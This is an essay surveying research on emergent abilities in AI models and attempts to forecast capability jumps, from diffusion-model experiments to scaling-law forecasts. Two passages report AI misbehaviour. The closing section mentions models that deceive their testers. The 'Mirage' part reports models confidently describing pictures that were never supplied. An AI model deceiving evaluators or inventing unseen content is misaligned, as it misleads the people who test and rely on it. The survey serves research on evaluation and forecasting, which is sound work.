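Products like Veo 3 are too complicated to show why a new ability appears when it does. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied the question with small diffusion models that drew circles and triangles. Each shape was red or blue and large or small. The researchers trained the models on large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. The training data included no small blue triangles, which differ from large red circles in all three features.

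To score a drawing of a small blue triangle, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that its shape, size and colour were right. This invented example shows what multiplication does:

| Stage of training | Right shape | Right size | Right colour | Average | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 60% | 10% | 43% | 4% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% | 8% |
| Late | 90% | 90% | 95% | 92% | 77% |

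Between the early and middle stages, the model gets much better at shape and size, but it still makes nearly everything red, so almost none of its drawings are small blue triangles. Once it learns the colour, the score rises sharply because the model had already improved at shape and size.

The real models followed a similar course. They drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data, while most objects stayed red until the tenth. They suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles around the fortieth pass.

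Okawa and colleagues prefer the stricter score and call the smooth average deceptive, just as Wei defended exact scores for arithmetic. The models' control of colour did improve late, so the scoring created only part of the jump.

They also offer a simple formula for tasks that need *n* separate skills. If a model has a probability *p* of learning each skill at any step, never forgets one and learns them independently, then:

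chance of having all the skills after *t* steps = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.05, a model has an even chance of learning one skill within about 14 steps, three skills within about 31, and thirty within about 74. Tasks that combine more skills take longer to learn, but the time grows more slowly than the number of skills. After 10 steps, the chance of having any one skill is already 40%, but the chance of having all three is only 6%, so an observer would see little sign of the coming improvement.

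The jump in this experiment happened during training, but Okawa and colleagues suggest that the same multiplication may partly explain jumps between model sizes. They warn against applying their results directly to large models. Tests on celebrity photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the features, only partly supported the pattern, because the model learned one unseen combination before it had mastered the combinations in its training data.

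### An ability that ordinary prompts missed

A model may also be able to draw something before ordinary prompts can get it to do so. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained similar models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced them after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.

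The researchers then tried two other methods. In one, they used a prompt that asked for a stronger blue than they wanted. In the other, they added the component for "blue" directly to the numbers inside the network, much as Anthropic's researchers steered Claude with emotion vectors. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, including the runs in which ordinary prompts never worked.

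The remaining delay came mostly from the part of the network that reads the prompt. When Park and colleagues took this part from a fully trained model and put it into copies from earlier in training, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. During the delay, the model could already combine the features but had not yet learned to connect the prompt with that ability.

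None of the methods worked before about 6,000 training steps. Park and colleagues conclude that the hidden ability itself appeared suddenly, rather than building up gradually as in grokking. Their evidence comes mainly from very simple pictures, but they found a similar delay with photographs. After 2 million steps, one model still did not draw women in hats when asked, although changing its internal numbers had produced such images from about 500,000 steps onward.

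The result fits Lu and colleagues' argument about instruction tuning, and it means that an ability may have appeared before users first saw it.

### Tests with the pictures removed

Removing pictures from a test can reveal how much of a model's score depends on them. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tried this with four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six widely used tests of visual understanding. They calculated:

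mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the pictures. Guessing explains some of this. On a test with four options, a model that scores 75% with pictures and guesses at random without them would still have a mirage score of 33%. But the models did much better than that, apparently by using clues in the questions and general knowledge, such as which diseases are common.

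Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat both the leading image models and human radiologists. When a picture was missing, models often described one in confident detail without mentioning that it wasn't there. Their accuracy fell when the researchers told them there was no picture and asked them to guess, so tests that use this instruction may underestimate how well models can answer from text alone.

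The models scored higher with pictures, so they could see something, but these results show that a high score on a visual exam can come largely from language. That also applies to GPT-4's exam scores in 2023, and it is a reason to distrust any jump in a visual test that nobody repeated without the pictures. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the picture to find those that may not depend on it. Matching answers are only an indirect sign, because a model could look carefully at an X-ray and reach the same answer it would have guessed.

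Some newer tests make it much harder to guess the answer without seeing the picture. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without pictures and removed the questions they could still answer. In *MM-CoT* (2025), which uses wrong options designed to block shortcuts, removing the picture reduced accuracy by 30–60%. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tests models on optical illusions and strange scenes. GPT-4-Turbo scored 39.6% without the pictures, compared with 29.1% for random guessing, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.2% with them. We can't attribute the whole 30-point gap to vision, because Gemini 3 Pro is also a much newer model.

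The clearest result comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 tasks about pictures and videos. When GPT-6 Astra attempted the tasks without seeing the pictures or videos, it passed 67 at least once in three attempts but only 4 all three times. One question was whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat. Astra answered correctly on its first attempt and incorrectly on the next two, as it might if it were guessing. A good score on this test would therefore be strong evidence of visual ability. Researchers would have to give the test to the models of 2023 as well to find out when that ability improved.

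### Emotions in faces and voices

The 2023 claims about models' emotional fluency were mostly about text, which often states feelings outright. Recognising emotion in a video can be harder because a person's words, voice and face may conflict. *EmoMM* (2026), a test built around such conflicts, gives the example of a person who speaks affectionate words in a subdued voice, with reddened eyes and trembling lips that reveal distress. A model that relied on the words would miss the distress.

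Some models rely too heavily on either sound or picture when identifying emotions. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) used clips in which the sound suggested one emotion and the picture another. Several models built for audio and video did much worse when the picture showed the true emotion than when the sound did. They gave more attention to the sound even though the picture took up far more of their input. In one model, an eight-second clip became 2,048 visual tokens and 93 audio tokens.

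*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven recent models on clips with some of the signals damaged or missing. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 6.70 for noticing physical cues but 5.32 for working out the emotion behind them. The same model was the main judge of the answers, including its own, so the exact scores may be unreliable. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a model can tell whether someone is crying from grief or relief just because it notices the crying or writes movingly about grief.

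## 2023 to 2026: attempts to predict jumps in advance

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* made unpredictability part of the definition of an emergent ability. Researchers can test this directly by making a forecast from smaller models and comparing it with a larger model's results. The shape of the curve alone doesn't show whether a change was predictable, because test scores can jump when predicted or rise gradually from a point nobody foresaw, as they did when Du and colleagues' models passed a certain loss.

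### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI made two forecasts for GPT-4 and published the results in its technical report. The first was of GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. Researchers trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and fitted this formula:

loss = a × C^b + c

C is the computing used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing OpenAI used. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and it was accurate.

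The second forecast was of an ability. HumanEval is a test in which a model writes short Python functions, and its pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The researchers registered their forecasts before training finished. They had set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the published graph. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

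This is good evidence that a thousandfold extrapolation can work for a practical skill. But the formula only works for problems that even the small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, which were where an ability was most likely to appear where there had been none.

OpenAI also gave an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model reads about someone who took a bet and must judge whether it was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds at the time, but the test uses cases where the outcome suggests the wrong answer, such as a foolish bet that happened to win. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, and GPT-4 reversed that trend when it would have been expected to do badly.

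The task came from a competition for tasks on which larger models do worse, so it is not typical. The graph compares GPT-4 with older models from OpenAI's public service, not with the smaller models built for the forecasts, so size may not be the only reason for the reversal.

### Counting rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast scores using models that almost always fail. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it gets one or two answers right or reaches a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of right answers divided by the number of attempts.

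They expected success rates to follow nearly the same formula as OpenAI's, with the number of parameters, N, in place of computing:

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

This invented example shows why the extra attempts help. Each model is larger than the last by the same factor, and each increase in size halves the negative logarithm of the success rate.

| Model | −log(success rate) | Success rate | Expected score on 20 questions, one attempt each | Average attempts per success |
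|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.005% | 0.001 | 22,000 |
| B | 5 | 0.7% | 0.1 | 150 |
| C | 2.5 | 8% | 1.6 | 12 |
| D | 1.25 | 29% | 5.7 | 3.5 |

If A and B each had one attempt at each question, both would probably score zero, and a researcher would see no progress between them. With thousands of attempts, the researcher would see that B succeeds about 150 times as often as A. If the researcher also knows that the formula holds, they can use the results from A and B to forecast the scores of C and D, which would otherwise seem sudden.

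Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and ordinary text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of one with 2.4 billion. For one forecast, they fitted a single curve to the average success rate. For the other, they fitted a separate curve for each question and also used the loss on correct answers where successes were too rare.

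| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Understanding dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% error reported in the paper's abstract is for the question-by-question forecast in the first row. On the emoji puzzle, which Quanta Magazine had used to introduce the subject, the same method's forecast was 19% too high, and the simpler method was closer. Still, all the forecasts were roughly the right size for tasks that the models nearly always failed.

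The forecasts didn't reach very far ahead. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, or about 2.6 times the compute, and it still failed at least 94% of the time. Hu and colleagues did not show they could predict when a model would become reliable.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that the formula didn't fit. On five of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, success rates grew faster and faster compared with the formula, which they called accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge. They fitted curves to these eight tasks afterwards but didn't forecast them.

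They argue that a long chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the success rate rises quickly at first as the model improves on the easy steps, then slows because the hardest step limits it. They suggest instead that a model may contain several ways of solving a problem. A crude method might work best in small models, while a better one starts out much worse but improves faster and eventually takes over. A forecast based on small models would track the crude method and miss the change. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not look inside the models for the competing methods.

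PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small models' progress. It could in principle work for writing, since Hu and colleagues mention counting an answer as a pass if GPT-4 judges it better than GPT-4's own answer. Someone could count how often a small model's condolence letter is judged better than a good human one. But no reader could judge 100,000 letters, so the forecast would depend on a model's judgments.

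### Fine-tuning small models

When every existing model does no better than guessing on a task, there may be no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a trend by giving models extra training on the task itself, called fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models began to beat guessing at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of development, than models that were only given examples in a prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still.

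They described each curve as a flat line that bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Next they fitted a formula for how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

By following this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, they could estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

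Snell and colleagues tested the method by using saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA to forecast the bend for four tests: MMLU's exam questions, GSM8K's maths problems, common sense and judgements about grammar. They checked the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss, the margin they had chosen for success.

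An error of 0.1 in the loss could mean a large error in model size. In a separate experiment with Meta's LLaMA 2, the researchers calculated that lowering the loss by about 0.15 would take a model with 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

By leaving out the more advanced copies of the small model, Snell and colleagues also measured how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability needed 4.3 times as much computing as the best model used in the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. Even a forecast with the longest of these leads could not have reached from Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model to the 540-billion-parameter one, which used almost nine times as much computing. They contrast their result with OpenAI's forecast, which covered a thousandfold increase in computing, but OpenAI had an easier task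 because its small models could already solve some problems.

The LLaMA 2 experiment used APPS, a hard programming test on which the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems. Snell and colleagues forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to test the forecast.

They also don't know why fine-tuning works as an early warning. It may speed up a change that more ordinary training would have brought, or it may expose an ability the model already has. In the second case, the model would be like the image models that could draw small blue circles before ordinary prompts could get them to, and predicting when an ability will "appear" would partly mean predicting when prompts will start to reveal it.

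### Common factors across public models

Both methods need a series of similar models, which few researchers can afford to train. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. Some families gain much more ability than others from the same amount of computing, so plotting ability against computing for all the models gives a messy curve.

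Ruan and colleagues therefore collected the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and other skills. They looked for a few underlying factors, much as a coach might summarise a decathlete's ten events by speed, strength and endurance. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each model family, this first factor rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

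They then used the factors to predict accuracy on a different task:

accuracy = σ(w₁ × factor 1 + w₂ × factor 2 + w₃ × factor 3 + b)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula. The researchers fitted the weights, w₁ to w₃, and the constant b to weaker models, then tested the formula on stronger ones. They usually used 47 models for fitting, none trained with more computing power than the smallest LLaMA 2, and the other 30 for testing.

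The target tasks included four from the 2022 list of emergent abilities: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Accuracy followed a smooth S-curve on all four, and the factors predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to fit the curve to even weaker models, because many of the original 47 already gave almost perfect answers. The same approach also predicted GPT-4's scores on multi-step tasks from the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

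Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models. By September they had tested them on 20 new models, including Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the forecasts for the four tasks held up well. Because they had fixed the formulas in advance, they could not have adjusted them to fit the new results.

But the method needs a model's scores on the standard tests. It can show someone who has just received a new model that an apparently surprising skill goes along with ordinary ones. To forecast that skill before training, though, a developer would first have to forecast those scores. The method also used some models that scored slightly better than chance, while Snell and colleagues tried to forecast from models that did not.

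### Multiple-choice questions

OpenAI published a forecast of performance on programming problems, which a model can't solve by choosing a letter at random. Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options as well as how much it gives the right one. Suppose every question has four options and the model always gives the right one a probability of 40%. If it divides the remaining 60% equally, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers every question correctly. If it gives the whole 60% to one wrong option, it gets every question wrong.

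A longer test doesn't remove the problem, because these differences may not cancel out. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computing increases, so such forecasts may be possible. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of a wrong one could vary by several orders of magnitude, and they did not test whether anyone could forecast it.

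### Averages that can hide a jump

Ruan and colleagues found smooth curves on tasks where the 2022 graphs, each drawn from only a few models, had shown jumps. They used dozens of models, so gaps between model sizes were much less likely to make gradual improvement look like a jump. But pooling models from many families can also make a real jump look gradual.

If ten families of models each jump from 0 to 80% on a test, but at ten different sizes, their average will rise 8 points at a time, even though no family improved gradually. Chance differences between training runs can smooth the average in the same way. To rule this out, researchers would have to plot each family separately, with enough sizes in each to locate a jump.

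Ruan and colleagues' factors partly address this problem by ordering models by ability instead of size. If every family made the jump at the same level of general ability, scores should rise very steeply at that level. But an S-curve is smooth by design, so the individual scores near the bend are better evidence than the fitted line.

A test for jumps can also be too weak to find any. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) fitted a straight line to the scores of four programming models and called an ability emergent only if the scores were on average more than 10 points away from the line. In their bug-fixing example, the models scored 0, 0, 0 and 1%, and the researchers concluded that progress was not emergent. But with a top score of 1%, there was hardly any ability to explain. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 80% would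 not count as emergent under this rule either, because a line fitted to only four models tilts towards the last score.

The relationship between computing and scores can also change over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the best scores at each level of computing in four periods of a public leaderboard. On several tests, including GSM8K, scores rose a lot between the first period and the second, so a forecast fitted to the first period would have been too low. By the third period, more computing brought little or no improvement on any test except MMLU. The paper attributes this to tests that were too old or had leaked into the training data.

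New training methods can also make a forecast wrong. A formula based only on the size and initial training of earlier models could not have accounted for the improvement that DeepSeek-R1-Zero got from reinforcement learning.

### Warning of dangerous abilities

Snell and colleagues give deception, help with biological weapons and writing malicious software as examples of abilities that policymakers would want to know about in advance. As a precaution, a developer could use their method to fine-tune a current model on a dangerous task and treat early success as a sign that the next model may do the task without fine-tuning. But the researchers warn that fine-tuning may be less informative for tasks that combine many skills, as many dangerous tasks would.

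Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general ability tends not to improve in large, sudden jumps, and that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and may come from how researchers measure them. This matters for its safety plans because a simultaneous jump in many abilities would be harder to handle than steady progress. The evidence includes Ruan and colleagues' smooth general factor and a 2024 study that predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing.

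An average is a poor guide to one dangerous skill, though. With 17 tasks, a model could do 17 points better than expected on one task and raise the average by only a point. According to the same document, performance on individual tasks is often unpredictable even when overall performance is predictable. Most reported jumps are no larger than 50 points, it says, and GPT-4's result on hindsight neglect is one of the exceptions. A 50-point rise could still take a model from almost never completing a cyberattack to succeeding half the time.

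Nolfi distinguishes forecasting which abilities a particular model will have from forecasting the full range of abilities that language models could develop. He suggests that models trained to predict human writing should not acquire abilities unknown to humans. If so, safety researchers could at least list the abilities to test for, though the list would include every dangerous thing people know how to do. The argument is weaker for models that learn partly by trial and error, as reasoning models do.

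Hu and colleagues' results suggest that even a formula that fits all the small models well may fail on the next one, because an unknown method inside the model could overtake the one that produced its early successes. They conclude that reliable forecasts of such abilities require a better understanding of how the models work. Barez and colleagues worry that models' abilities may outgrow researchers' understanding of them, and that tests of behaviour can miss a model that deceives its testers.

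Looking inside a network may sometimes give earlier warning of a jump than its scores do. Neel Nanda's team could follow grokking this way, but only because they had first worked out how a fully trained network did addition. Someone forecasting an entirely new ability would not yet have such a network to study.
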